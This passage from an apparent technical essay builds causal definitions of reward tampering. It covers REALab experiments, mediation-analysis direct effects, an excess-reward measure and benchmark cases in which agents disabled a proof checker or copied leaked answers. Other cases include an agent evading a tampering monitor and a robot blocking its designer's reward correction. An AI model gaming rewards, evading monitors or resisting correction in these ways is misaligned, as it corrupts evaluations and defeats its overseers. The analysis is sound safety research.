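The REALab platform is designed around this point. Ordinary simulators deliver the reward through a separate channel that the agent's actions cannot affect. Kumar and colleagues call this the secure feedback assumption and reject it as unrealistic for agents that share a world with their feedback mechanisms. REALab has no separate reward channel. A program writes each reward into a register, usually a pair of blocks whose distance apart represents the number, and the agent learns from whatever value the register holds at the time of reading. The blocks are in the same simulated rooms as the apples the agent is supposed to collect and follow the same physics, so the agent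 can change the reward by pushing or carrying a block. Kumar and colleagues still assume that the program writes accurate rewards, which excludes reward gaming from the experiments.

The mathematical counterpart of REALab is the Corrupt Feedback MDP, a Markov decision process with a corruption function c. At each step t, the agent in state S_t takes an action A_t and submits a query K_t, and the designer's feedback function δ gives the true feedback:

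D_(t+1) = δ(S_t, K_t).

The agent receives c(S_(t+1), K_t, D_(t+1)) instead of the true feedback. If the feedback is an ordinary reward, the query is the action, the true feedback is the intended reward R*, and the output of c is the received reward R. Because c takes the next state, S_(t+1), as an input, an action corrupts the reward by changing the world. In REALab, a statistic φ that counts apples and ignores the blocks distinguishes this causal path from the intended one.

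The two routes are not always distinct. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a personal assistant that increases the magnification of a user's screen. This mostly changes the state of the world, but it also affects the feedback if part of a satisfaction survey becomes harder to notice.

REALab can measure corruption directly, as the difference between the value written to a register and the value read from it. This requires checking every register, because a separate register may hold the agent's score, which the reward program reads before it writes the reward. An agent that moves the score blocks can cause the program to write a false reward, which the reward register then stores without corruption. Comparing the received reward with the number of apples would detect interference with either register.

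In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained agents in a REALab room with small apples worth 1 and a large apple worth 10 behind a locked door. They counted an episode as tampering if the written and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10. A standard reinforcement learning agent tampered in 78% of episodes and collected apples worth 1.0 on average. An agent that learned from the true reward through a secure channel crossed the same threshold in 6% of episodes and collected apples worth 14.8 on average.

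The standard agent's observed returns were roughly 300 times as large as those in the secure setup. Because the total variation distance can't exceed 1, the expected return under a fixed rule could change by at most the full range of returns that the apples allow. An increase by a factor of 300 far exceeds that limit, so the bypassing path is obvious without comparing how many apples each agent collected. The range has to come from the intact reward process, because using the returns observed during tampering would make the bound hundreds of times looser.

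Uesato and colleagues also trained an agent with a penalty from a neural network that detects tampering, and ended the episode whenever the network's estimated probability of tampering exceeded 50%. The agent eventually learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without ending the episode. The tampering still inflated the agent's reward, so its effects did not cancel out. But the result suggests that training against a monitor can produce forms of tampering unlikely to arise by chance, and a monitor that detects only changes in reward might encourage tampering whose effects on reward cancel out.

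Their own remedy, decoupled approval, removes the bypassing path from the agent's training signal. The agent draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out one and asks for the supervisor's approval of the other. Only the action it carries out can move the blocks. If the resulting corruption adds the same amount to the feedback on every query, the choice of query affects the feedback only through the supervisor's judgement. The version of the method that adjusts the policy directly tampered in 6% of episodes, the same rate as the agent with the secure channel, and collected 13.7. An otherwise identical agent that asked about the action it was taking tampered in 18%. These figures are averages over two training runs. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that many realistic kinds of corruption do not add the same amount to the feedback on every query.

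## Actions the two conditions misclassify

An agent that does a little of its task while it tampers can fail to meet the unchanged-outcome condition, so the definition doesn't count it as tampering. This happens with the robot that tidies a little and covers its lens, because its floor is more likely to end up clean than if it had idled. The definition would also miss the standard agent in the REALab experiments, since it collected some apples as well as tampering, and an agent that stood still would have collected none.

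The total variation bound detects the tampering when the robot's reward rises by 0.73 while the outcomes shift by only 0.3. But it fails when the reference action is cleaning and the robot only covers the lens. The floor is then clean on 20% of days instead of 90%, while the reward rises by 0.135, well inside the bound of 0.7. The bound ignores whether the change in outcomes should raise or lower the reward. With an intact camera, the dirtier floor would have lowered the expected reward by 0.595, so any rise is suspicious. Measuring how suspicious requires separating the change in reward caused by the floor's condition from the change that bypasses it.

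### Direct effects

Causal mediation analysis is the branch of statistics that makes this kind of separation. In a standard example, a court hearing a discrimination case asks whether an employer would have made the same decision about someone of a different race with everything else the same. Race may also affect hiring through qualifications, but the court is asking only about its direct effect. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) distinguishes two direct effects, which differ in how they keep everything else the same.

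The controlled direct effect fixes the mediator at a chosen value. Write R(a, z) for the reward the robot would receive if it took action a and someone set the floor to z. Then

CDE(z) = E[R(a, z)] − E[R(a0, z)].

Covering the lens raises the reward by 1 − 0.10 = 0.90 on a dirty floor and by 1 − 0.95 = 0.05 on a clean one. If an action's controlled direct effect is nonzero on either floor, the action affects the reward through a path that bypasses the floor's state, even if the effects cancel on average. For example, if the robot covers its lens and also damages its reward program so that its average reward stays at 0.27, the controlled direct effect is −0.68 on a clean floor and +0.17 on a dirty one.

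The natural direct effect leaves the floor as it would have been under the reference action, which we can write as Z(a0):

E[R(a, Z(a0))] − E[R(a0, Z(a0))].

Pearl shows that in simple models this is an average of the controlled direct effects, weighted by how often each outcome occurs under the reference action. For covering the lens relative to idling, it is 0.73, which is the entire rise in reward.

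Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, call this the pure direct effect. They also describe a total direct effect, which leaves the floor as it is under the suspected action:

E[R(a, Z(a))] − E[R(a0, Z(a))].

The total change in reward can be split in two ways, one for each direct effect. Subtracting either direct effect from the total leaves an indirect effect, which is the part the action causes by changing the floor.

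| Action and reference | Change in reward | Pure direct + indirect | Total direct + indirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover, relative to idling | 0.73 | 0.73 + 0 | 0.73 + 0 |
| Tidy and cover, relative to idling | 0.73 | 0.73 + 0 | 0.475 + 0.255 |
| Cover, relative to cleaning | 0.135 | 0.135 + 0 | 0.73 − 0.595 |

The two splits disagree because a little tidying raises the reward by 0.255 when the camera is uncovered but has no effect on the reward when it is covered. Nabi and Benkeser (2026) note in *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* that the two splits agree when the action and the mediator do not interact in their effect on the outcome.

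The total direct effect is the better measure of tampering. It is the reward the robot would lose if the designer put the lens out of its reach and the floor stayed as it is. Covering the lens has a total direct effect of 0.73 relative to both idling and cleaning, since neither touches the camera. The pure direct effect falls to 0.135 when the reference is cleaning, because a freshly cleaned floor would have earned almost full reward even with a working camera.

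The pure direct effect can be zero even when the agent has tampered. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and for whom the treatment works only with aspirin. If we hold the aspirin at its untreated level of zero, the treatment has no effect. Similarly, suppose a floor is never clean at the end unless the robot cleans it. The robot cleans, which works 90% of the time, and fits a filter that makes the camera recognise every clean floor but doesn't change how it reads dirty ones. The pure direct effect relative to idling is zero, because the floor would always have been dirty if the robot had idled. The total direct effect is 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045.

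These effects also help describe what an agent gains by controlling a particular part of the world. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt et al.) says that an agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if, under every optimal policy, giving that variable alone the value it would have had under some other decision would change the agent's expected reward. The paper identifies this with Pearl's natural indirect effect through the variable. The robot's two best actions both cover the lens. Uncovering only the lens would cut the expected reward from 1 to 0.27 or 0.525, while changing only the floor would leave it at 1. So the robot has an incentive to control its lens but not its floor.

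### What the estimates require

To estimate a controlled direct effect, an experimenter can randomise both the action and the mediator. This is easy in the household example, where someone can spread dirt or sweep it up, cover the lens or leave it alone, and record the reward in all four combinations. Setting the quality of an essay or the health of a patient to a chosen value is harder, and *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) points out that direct interventions on mediators are often infeasible. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that the controlled approach gives no indirect effect, so it can't be used to measure how much of its reward an agent earned through the task.

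Natural direct effects are harder to estimate because they combine the reward under one action with the floor that the same day would have had under another, and we can't observe the same day under both actions. To estimate the effect from separate days, we have to assume cross-world independence, which means that R(a, z) is independent of Z(a0), at least among days with the same recorded background conditions. This holds for the robot because the camera's random errors are unrelated to what dirties the floor. If people tracking in mud also splashed the lens, it would hold only within muddy days and within quiet days, so we would have to record which days were muddy.

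Robins and colleagues show how the assumption can fail even when the data look free of confounding. They imagine two studies of ivermectin, a drug for river blindness. In the first, researchers assign the drug at random, and a clinic offers immune suppressants to patients whose eyes react badly to it. In the second, an observational study, there is no clinic and people choose whether to take the drug. The natural direct effect of the clinic is its effect on vision if people made the same choice about taking the drug as they would have in the observational study.

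Some people are more willing than others to accept medical care. In the observational study, which has no clinic treatment, this willingness influences who takes the drug. In the trial, it influences who accepts the clinic's treatment but not who gets the drug. Researchers can therefore estimate the controlled direct effects from the two studies. They can't estimate the natural direct effect without further assumptions, because the same willingness links people's choices in one study to their eyesight in the other. Nabi and Benkeser stress that researchers cannot verify cross-world independence from data. Without assuming it, they can often still calculate a range of possible values for the effect, but the range may be wide.

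One can also draw the mediator at random from its distribution under the reference action, instead of matching it day by day. Nabi and Benkeser call the resulting effects interventional effects and explain that they need no cross-world assumption. They also warn that these effects may not describe how a treatment works, and that doctors will rarely carry out such random regimes. The second objection matters less for a reward process, because an engineer can easily show a camera a random series of floors, 80% of them dirty.

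Interventional effects also give the right answer for the agent that switches from strict graders to generous ones. Suppose an experimenter randomly chooses which half of all the tasks gets finished, regardless of which tasks the agent chose to work on. The mean reward is then 0.35 whether the agent chose tasks with strict graders or generous ones, so the direct effect is zero, as the causal graph implies.

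### Splitting a composite action

Robins and colleagues develop a way to study direct effects by dividing the treatment into components that an experimenter could vary separately. Their method does not require setting the mediator or comparing two versions of the same day. Ideally, one component affects the outcome only through the mediator and the other affects it only by other routes. Tidying and covering the lens are two such components.

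| | Lens uncovered | Lens covered |
|---|---|---|
| No tidying | clean floor 0.2, reward 0.27 | clean floor 0.2, reward 1 |
| A little tidying | clean floor 0.5, reward 0.525 | clean floor 0.5, reward 1 |

Within each row, covering the lens changes the reward but not the floor. Tidying with the lens covered therefore meets both conditions of the original definition if the reference action is the same tidying with the lens uncovered. The reward rises by 0.475, which is the total direct effect. The top row gives the pure direct effect, 0.73. An experimenter can have the robot carry out all four combinations on different days, so an ordinary randomised experiment is enough. In REALab, the corresponding reference would be an agent that collects the same apples without moving the blocks.

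The components don't have to be physical parts of the original action. *Generalized interpretation and identification of separable effects in competing event settings* (2020) explains that separate treatments can stand in for them under additional assumptions, which a future randomised experiment could in principle disprove. For example, a person could hang the picture over the lens while the robot tidies, as long as the picture affects the camera in the same way as when the robot hangs it. The table can also be used to check the split into components. If the chance of a clean floor fell from 0.5 to 0.45 when the robot both tidied and covered the lens, perhaps because the trip to the camera used up cleaning time, then the covering component would affect the floor.

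Some actions can't be separated into a part that affects the reward through the task outcome and a part that affects it only by other routes. *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (2020) gives the example of knee surgery with walking speed as the mediator. The quality of the artificial knee and that of the surgeon are separate components, but both probably affect walking speed, so neither works only by other routes. *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect* (2025) identifies a related problem when the treatment changes something that affects both the mediator and the outcome. For example, if the robot turns off the ceiling light, it cleans badly because it can't see, and the camera misses the dirt for the same reason. The designer can't separate these two effects by changing what the robot does, but could replace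 the camera with one that works in the dark and see how much the reward falls.

### Repairs and submitted work

The two conditions also produce false positives. Suppose the camera is stuck and reads "clean" with probability 0.10 whatever the floor looks like, so an idle robot has a 0.10 chance of reward. If the robot repairs the camera and otherwise idles, the chance of reward rises to 0.27 while the chance of a clean floor stays at 0.2, so the repair meets both conditions.

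Requiring the average reward to rise excludes removing a picture from the lens, but it still wrongly counts this repair as tampering, because repairing the stuck camera raises the robot's average reward by 0.17. It also wrongly excludes jamming a working camera, which lowers the average by 0.17. The any-change version counts both acts as tampering, since it is symmetric and they involve the same pair of reward distributions in opposite order.

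Measuring direct effects doesn't solve the problem. The repair has a direct effect of 0.17, none of it through the floor, and splitting the action only confirms this. Mediation analysis measures how much reward bypasses the floor, but it doesn't show whether the reward process was working properly before or after the action.

Submitting finished work causes a similar false alarm. Suppose an agent has written a program and can either submit it for grading or leave it on its own disk. If φ records only the program's quality, the outcome is the same either way, but the agent gets a reward only if it submits. Submitting then counts as tampering relative to not submitting. Adding delivery to φ removes this false alarm, but there is no equivalent fix for repairs. If φ included the camera's condition, repairing the camera and covering its lens would both change the outcome, so neither would count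 as tampering.

### Reward in excess of the intended reading

What separates a repair from sabotage is the way the camera is supposed to work. The intended reading rule k* supplies this missing standard. Let m*(z) be the mean reward that k* gives after outcome z, which is 0.95 for a clean floor and 0.10 for a dirty one. The excess reward of an action is the difference between the mean reward the agent actually receives and the mean that k* predicts from the outcomes:

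Excess(a) = E[R | do(a)] − Σ_z P(z | do(a)) m*(z).

| Action | Actual mean reward | Predicted from the floor | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Clean | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0 |
| Cover the lens | 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Tidy a little and cover the lens | 1 | 0.525 | 0.475 |
| Idle with the stuck camera | 0.10 | 0.27 | −0.17 |
| Repair the stuck camera, then idle | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0 |

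Honest cleaning changes the reward a great deal but has no excess. Tidying a little and covering the lens has a large excess, even though it improves the floor. The repair brings the excess back to zero.

The excess also shows what the original definition was measuring. Any change in mean reward splits into two parts:

E[R | do(a)] − E[R | do(a0)] = Σ_z [P(z | do(a)) − P(z | do(a0))] m*(z) + [Excess(a) − Excess(a0)].

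The change in mean reward from one action to another is the sum of two parts, the change that the different outcomes should produce and the change in excess. For covering the lens relative to cleaning, the parts are −0.595 and 0.73, which add up to 0.135. If the outcomes have the same distribution under both actions, the first part is zero, so any change in mean reward is a change in excess. If the reference action also leaves the reward process working as designed, its excess is zero. The excess of the suspected action then equals its total direct effect, provided the calculation includes every common cause of the outcome and the reward.

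Calculating the excess takes less experimental work than estimating a direct effect, because nobody has to set the floor by hand or split the robot's action. The calculation requires only the distribution of floors under the suspected action, the mean reward, and k*.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) presents an earlier measure of this kind. It gives each state of the world a true reward and an observed reward, and a corruption function that turns the first into the second. Sensor errors may make the observed reward too high or too low, so the measure applies to broken cameras as well as covered ones. It compares the observed reward with the true one, whereas k* allows for the errors of a camera that works normally. For example, idling earns 0.07 more than its intended reward of 0.2, but its excess is zero.

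They also use "corruption" more broadly, to include reward gaming. One of their examples is a boat in a racing game that circles a lagoon and hits the same targets repeatedly while losing every race. If φ records the targets hit and k* describes the scoring rule as written, the boat has no excess reward.

### Where the intended reading comes from

Received rewards alone aren't enough to determine k*. The 2017 paper proves a general version of this in terms of regret, the amount of true reward an agent loses by not following the best policy. If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, any policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

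The proof pairs each possible world with an opposite one. In the second world, every true reward r becomes 1 − r, and the corruption function changes to cancel this out. The agent observes the same rewards in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both, and it loses in one whatever true reward it gains in the other. In the paper's example, a robot gets full reward for standing in a shower, perhaps because the water short-circuits its sensor. The robot can't tell from the rewards alone whether the shower reward is false, or whether it is genuine and the reward for baking cakes is false.

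Information about k* therefore has to come from somewhere else. One of the paper's assumptions is that the designers have made sure some states are free of corruption, such as those in which the agent is back in the lab. For the household robot, an engineer could show a protected camera floors known to be clean or dirty and count its readings. Small calibration errors produce small amounts of excess. If the camera reads "clean" on 12% of dirty floors and the engineer's estimate is 10%, even an idle robot has an excess of 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016.

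The excess can also be misleading when k* leaves out a common cause of outcomes and rewards. Finished work earns an average of 0.7 across both types of grader, so a rule based only on completion predicts a mean reward of 0.35 when half the tasks are finished. An agent that finishes only the generous graders' tasks receives a mean reward of 0.5, an apparent excess of 0.15. Letting k* depend on the type of grader originally assigned to each task reduces the excess to zero.

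Averaging can also hide errors. The robot that covers its lens and damages its reward program has an excess of zero, because it loses 0.2 × 0.68 = 0.136 on clean floors and gains 0.8 × 0.17 = 0.136 on dirty ones. Adding the absolute values of the two errors instead gives 0.272. This calculation requires the mean reward after each outcome, so the experimenter has to record whether each reward followed a clean or a dirty floor.

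Submitting finished work no longer looks like tampering under this measure, even if φ records only quality. If k* assigns a good program a mean reward of 0.9 and the agent receives 0.9 on average, submission has an excess of zero. But leaving the program on the disk has an excess of −0.9, which wrongly suggests a grading fault. Including delivery in φ is still the better solution, because k* can then assign unsubmitted work the correct reward of zero.

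### Who caused the deviation

An excess shows that the reward process is inaccurate, but not who made it so. If a visitor hangs a picture over the lens before the day begins, the robot has an excess of 0.73 even if it idles all day. The corruption function in the 2017 paper has the same limitation. It depends only on the state, so the robot in the shower gets the same false reward whether it walked in on purpose or somebody left it there.

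To attribute the deviation to the agent, we still need a reference action a0. The agent's contribution relative to that action is Excess(a) − Excess(a0). If the robot idles when the visitor has covered the lens, its contribution relative to idling is zero. If it removes the picture, its contribution is −0.73, which brings the excess to zero.

A simple rule counts an action as tampering if it moves the excess further from zero than the reference action does, and as repair if it moves the excess closer. Repairing the stuck camera takes the excess from −0.17 to 0, and jamming a working camera takes it from 0 to −0.17, so the rule classifies the first as repair and the second as tampering. The rule works less well when a repair overshoots. Suppose the robot replaces the stuck camera with one that gives an idle robot a 0.40 chance of reward. The excess goes from −0.17 to +0.13, which is closer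 to zero, so the replacement counts as a repair even though the robot now gets more reward than it should. A stricter rule could also flag any action that creates a positive excess where the reference action has none.

The choice of reference matters most when an agent stops its designer from correcting a fault. Suppose an error in the robot's reward program makes it read 60% of dirty floors as clean instead of 10%. An idle robot then has a 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.67 chance of reward, an excess of 0.40 over the chance with a correct program. The designer sends a corrected program by radio early in the morning, before the robot's first reading. If the robot switches off its radio before the correction arrives and then idles, its chance of reward stays at yesterday's level, so comparing today with yesterday shows no change. If the robot had idled with its radio on, it would have received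 the correction and its chance of reward would have been 0.27. Relative to that reference, switching off the radio accounts for the whole excess of 0.40.

Suppose the robot can receive the correction only by driving to its charging dock. If it stays away, its contribution is zero when measured against idling, but 0.40 when measured against driving to the dock. As with the loose picture that slides over the lens, whether this counts as reward tampering depends on what the robot was supposed to do.

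*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* describes a gridworld with this structure, in which visiting the user corrects the agent's faulty reward function. Everitt and colleagues count walking around the user as tampering, because not avoiding the user is one of the conditions under which they say the program is supposed to work. One agent they propose pursues the reward function that would have resulted from following the safe policy of staying with the user. This agent has no reason to avoid the user, because the reward function it pursues already includes the correction.

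The safe policy here serves much the same purpose as a reference action, and a poor choice can cause problems. Everitt and colleagues note that such an agent may ignore a real correction if the user would not have made it under the safe policy. Suppose the designer sees the household robot knock over a vase and adds a penalty for breakages. If the safe policy is to stay at the dock, the robot would not have knocked anything over under that policy, and the designer would have had no reason to add the penalty. The robot may therefore ignore the penalty.

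## Choosing the task-relevant statistic

The two conditions, the direct effects and the excess reward all depend on φ, the rule that picks out the part of the world the task is about. For the household robot, φ is easy to choose because the designer cares about the floor and installed the camera to look at it. In many real tasks, what the designer wants differs from what the reward function reads, and two reasonable choices of φ can lead to opposite verdicts on the same behaviour. If the reference action stays the same, making φ less detailed can add tampering verdicts but cannot remove them.

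### More detail, fewer tampering verdicts

A statistic ψ is finer than a statistic φ if the value of ψ determines the value of φ, so that φ(W) = g(ψ(W)) for some function g. For example, ψ might record the state of the floor and the dishes, and φ only the floor.

Now fix the reference action a0 and suppose that an action a tampers under ψ. The distribution of ψ(W) is then the same under a as under a0. To find the probability that φ takes some value z, add up the probabilities of all the values y of ψ that g turns into z:

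P(φ(W) = z | do(a), h) = Σ_(y: g(y) = z) P(ψ(W) = y | do(a), h).

Every term on the right has the same value under action a as under a0, so the sum does too, and action a meets the unchanged-outcome condition under φ. The changed-reward condition doesn't involve the statistic, so it still holds. Any action that tampers under ψ therefore also tampers under φ.

This works only if the reference action stays fixed. If φ has only one possible value, covering the lens alone is not tampering relative to tidying a little and also covering it, because both earn a reward of 1. With a finer statistic that records the floor, covering the lens is tampering relative to idling.

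The least detailed statistic possible is a φ with only one value, and under it even honest cleaning counts as tampering. At the other extreme, suppose ψ(W) includes the register that holds the received reward. Then R is a function of ψ(W), so if ψ(W) has the same distribution under both actions, R does too, and no action can meet both conditions for tampering.

Recording extra detail in φ makes tampering easier to miss. Suppose the designer adds the robot's battery level because a flat battery is a nuisance. If the trip to the camera uses 1% of the charge, a robot that covers the lens ends the day with slightly less charge than one that idles. The outcomes now differ, so covering the lens no longer counts as tampering. The same happens whenever φ records a trace that the tampering reliably leaves.

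If φ records too little detail, it causes false alarms. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 only when both the floor and the dishes are clean, and has time to do each job on half of all days. If it picks the days for each job independently, both are clean on a quarter of days and the mean reward is 0.25. If it does both jobs on the same days, both are clean on half of days and the mean reward is 0.5. Either way, the floor is clean on half of days, and so are the dishes. Doing both jobs on the same days therefore counts as tampering if φ records only the floor or only the dishes, but as earning the reward if φ records the two together.

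### Four candidates

The full world state is the easiest statistic to specify because it requires no judgment about the task, but it includes the reward register, so no action counts as tampering. Removing only the register from φ doesn't help. Physical laws that the robot can't change determine the register's contents from the floor, the lens and the wiring, so no action can change the reward while leaving the rest of the world unchanged. The designer would also have to remove the lens, the wiring and everything else that carries the reading, which means deciding which parts of the world are instruments and which belong to the task.

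Another candidate is the intended reward R*. To use it, the designer must know how good every outcome is, and a designer who could compute that might simply train the agent on it. R* also doesn't distinguish between outcomes of equal value. Suppose the designer values clean floors and clean dishes equally, but the reward function mistakenly gives 1 for a clean floor and 0.8 for clean dishes. A robot that switches from dishes to floors gets more reward while R* stays the same, so the definition would classify the switch as tampering, even though the robot only exploited a misspecified reward function.

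R* works especially badly when agents almost never reach the goal. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026), a collection of anecdotes about unexpected behaviour in AI systems, describes agents trained on the dungeon game NetHack. A player wins by fetching an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and returning to the surface. Wins are so rare that they provide almost no training signal, so researchers commonly train agents on the game's score instead. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed near the top of the dungeon and repeatedly killed monsters there. If φ records only whether the agent wins, these agents count as tampering relative to standing still. But so does an agent that fights its way ten levels down and then dies, because φ is "no" for nearly every agent.

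A third candidate is the set of intended features, which are those the designer built the reward function to read. They are the floor in the household example and the targets in a boat race that awards points for hitting them. Everitt and colleagues loosely define how such features relate to the reward function's input, based on how intervening on a feature would affect that input. Hanging a picture over the lens also affects the input, so the designer still has to say which features are relevant.

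They also allow the relationship to vary within an intended range. An agent that shares a camera with its reward function changes what the camera shows whenever it turns its head, and this is not tampering if the designer expects it. The two conditions don't allow for this. If a robot with a camera on its head looks at the cleanest corner just before the daily reading, its reward rises while the floor stays the same, which meets both conditions. A designer who is happy for the robot to look in any direction would have to include the camera's direction in φ.

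The last candidate comes from the intended reading rule k*, which gives the probability of each reward in each state of the world if the camera and the program work as designed. Two states belong to the same group if k* gives them the same reward probabilities, and φ records only the group. This is the smallest statistic that determines the intended probability of every reward, because merging any of the groups would lose that information.

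The smallest statistic is the best choice for detecting interference with the reward process. If the process works as designed under both actions, and nothing else links outcomes with rewards, then the reward depends on the outcome through a fixed rule and no action tampers. A statistic that merges two of the groups can give a false alarm, because an action that moves the world from one group to the other changes the reward without interfering with the process, while φ stays the same. Every statistic that avoids such false alarms is therefore at least as fine as the smallest one and, by the result about finer statistics, cannot detect tampering that the smallest one misses.

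The smallest statistic can also detect tampering that the list of intended features misses. Suppose one camera watches the floor and another watches the dishes, and neither makes errors when uncovered. The robot gets a reward of 1 for each clean reading. The reference action is to clean the floor, which earns 1. The suspected action is to wash the dishes and cover the floor camera, which earns 2 because the covered camera also gives a clean reading. If φ lists the state of the floor and the state of the dishes, the outcome has changed and the reward counts as earned. The smallest statistic records only how many of the two are clean, which is one under both actions, so the suspected action counts as tampering.

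To use the smallest statistic, the designer has to know how the reward process responds to each outcome when it works properly. This is often easier than knowing what each outcome is worth, since the designer built the process and can calibrate it. But the statistic inherits every mistake in the reward rule, so the designer cannot use it to find reward gaming.

### A lagoon and some barometers

The covered camera is an easy case for all of these statistics except the full world state. Dharna and colleagues describe a similar case from a real experiment, in which people watched video clips of a robotic claw and judged in which clip the claw came closer to grasping an object. The learning agent put the claw between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to hold the object. φ records whether the claw grasped the object, either because the designers wanted a grasp or because they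 asked the judges to look for one. On both readings, the outcome is the same as if the claw had stayed away, but the reward is higher. The researchers solved the problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent that circled a lagoon instead of racing did well when measured by score but badly when measured by finishing the race. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that most people understand the game's aim as finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim. In the lagoon, the agent could repeatedly knock over three targets by timing its movement to catch them as they reappeared. Its average score was 20% higher than that of human players, even though it repeatedly caught fire, crashed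 into other boats and went the wrong way.

Whether circling the lagoon is tampering, relative to staying at the starting line, depends on φ, as it does for the boat that steps back and forth on an arrow tile. Circling is tampering if φ records whether the boat finishes the race, but not if φ counts the targets hit. It is also not tampering under the smallest statistic, because the game's software counted the hits correctly.

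Stuart Armstrong also discusses the CoastRunners case in *Defining AI wireheading* and leans towards not calling it wireheading, because the game is a small world and going round hitting targets is roughly what the agent is there to do. He would be more willing to use the term if an agent got a high score in SimCity by going round in circles, since that score should reflect how well the player builds and runs a city. This suggests that the more a score is meant to represent, the stronger the case for a φ that measures more than the scoring rule does.

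Dharna and colleagues also conclude from the lagoon that researchers can't analyse a reward function without considering the environment. If the targets had stayed down once hit, a boat could have collected many points only by moving along the course. The target count and progress in the race would then have risen together, and the designers' choice between them as φ would have mattered much less.

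Armstrong's main example is an AI that controls the weather and is rewarded for increasing air pressure. It could rewrite its internal reward counter, alter the wire to the counter, threaten the people who decide what signal the wire carries, or set the world's barometers to show high pressure. He regards all of these as clear wireheading. If φ is average atmospheric pressure and the reference action is to do nothing, they also meet the two conditions for tampering, because each raises the reward without changing the pressure.

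His next case is an AI that builds a small dome around each barometer and pumps in extra air. He counts this as wireheading too, but he doesn't count building a single dome around the whole planet. The small domes could grow and merge, so some cases in between must be unclear. The strict form of the unchanged-outcome condition works badly here, because even tiny domes raise the average pressure a little, so the AI's reward counts as earned.

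The excess reward fits Armstrong's intuition better. Suppose the domes contain every barometer, cover a fraction f of the earth's surface, raise the pressure inside by 10 millibars and leave the pressure outside unchanged. If the reward is the average barometer reading, it rises by 10. The true average, which a fair sample of barometers would have measured, rises by 10f, so the excess is 10(1 − f). For domes over a millionth of the surface the excess is 9.99999, and for one dome over the whole planet it is zero. One reader of Armstrong's post objected that no reasonably simple goal would lead an agent to build medium-sized domes. That may be true of an agent that carries out an optimal plan, but a definition also has to cover an agent halfway through building.

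In Armstrong's remaining case, an AI fills the atmosphere with carbon dioxide. He calls this a failure of alignment but not wireheading, because the AI acts on the same scale as its goal instead of manipulating a narrow measurement channel. If φ is average pressure, the outcome changes, so under the two conditions this isn't tampering either. If φ is the intended reward, it can count as tampering. Suppose the designers wanted higher pressure so that people would enjoy better weather. The AI has tampered if people enjoy the weather exactly as much as before, but not if the carbon dioxide makes them miserable, because then the intended reward has changed, even though this result is plainly worse.

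The same disagreement arises over schools that teach to the test. Armstrong does not count this as wireheading in typical cases, because teachers would drill students and have them memorise facts anyway. Under the causal definition, the school is tampering if φ records a broader education that the drilling leaves unchanged, but not if φ records the tested skills, which the drilling improves.

### Correct answers from a forbidden source

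AI agents that work on computers produce harder cases. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes two from Terminal-Bench 3, a collection of tasks for testing such agents. In both, the grading program ran separately, out of the agent's reach, and gave full reward.

One task was to prove a theorem in a formal language that a computer can check. The agent submitted a file that switched off the part of the checker needed to guarantee that a proof is valid. The grading program then rebuilt the project from scratch, as designed, and accepted an invalid proof. Submitting the same proof with the check on would have changed the reward but not the proof's validity. Switching off the check is therefore tampering whether φ is the intended reward, the intended features or the smallest statistic.

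The other task was to work out which records in a telecoms dataset belonged together. The agent found a public copy of the task that contained the hidden answers, downloaded the answers and converted them into the required format. In another run on the same task, an agent worked out its answer from the records and got the same reward.

If φ records only whether the answer is correct, copying a correct answer is not tampering relative to any reference, because a wrong answer is a different outcome and an honest correct answer earns the same reward. Adding the agent's route to φ can't change this, since a finer statistic can only remove tampering verdicts. The route has to be part of what counts as success. If φ is "yes" when the agent reached a correct answer from the permitted records and "no" otherwise, then a copied answer and a wrong answer are both "no". Only the copied answer earns a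 reward, so copying is tampering relative to submitting a wrong answer.

This φ requires W to include how the agent got its answer, since the final file doesn't contain that information. Someone must also decide which routes are acceptable. Zheng and colleagues have task authors write such decisions down. For the telecoms task, the task authors declare that the agent may use the records but not the published answers, that it submits only one file, and that someone must check whether it inferred its answer or copied it. The software can enforce many of a task's boundaries automatically, but people or auditing models must judge whether an accepted result means what the task authors intended.

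Such questions are common in practice. People found reward hacking in 252 of the 383 Terminal-Bench 3 runs they labelled. The full collection of labelled runs includes exploits that researchers deliberately elicited, so this isn't an estimate of how often agents cheat when left alone. Among the Terminal-Bench 3 exploits, the main types were shortcuts that only a judgement about meaning could rule out and agents' control over things the grader trusted. Zheng and colleagues examined six standard ways of isolating an agent from the grader, and none reduced the shortcuts.

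Including delivery in φ prevents the submission of a finished program from looking like tampering, but φ shouldn't record everything the agent delivers. In the proof task, one file contained both the proof and the setting that switched off the check. If φ recorded the whole file, the setting would be part of the outcome and the reward would count as earned. φ only needs to record whether a valid proof arrived.

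The same agent also tried to edit some stored build files and then gave up. The edit never became part of the submission, so it didn't affect the reward and wasn't tampering under the two conditions. Zheng and colleagues use a stricter standard and label an attempt to use a forbidden path as a violation even if it fails.

### A recommender that changes its users

Recommender systems choose which videos, articles or products to show people, and many learn from clicks or other signs of engagement. Such a system can do better by learning what its users like or by changing what they like. According to *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), training a recommender to do well over a long period gives it a direct incentive to shift users' preferences toward ones that are easier to satisfy.

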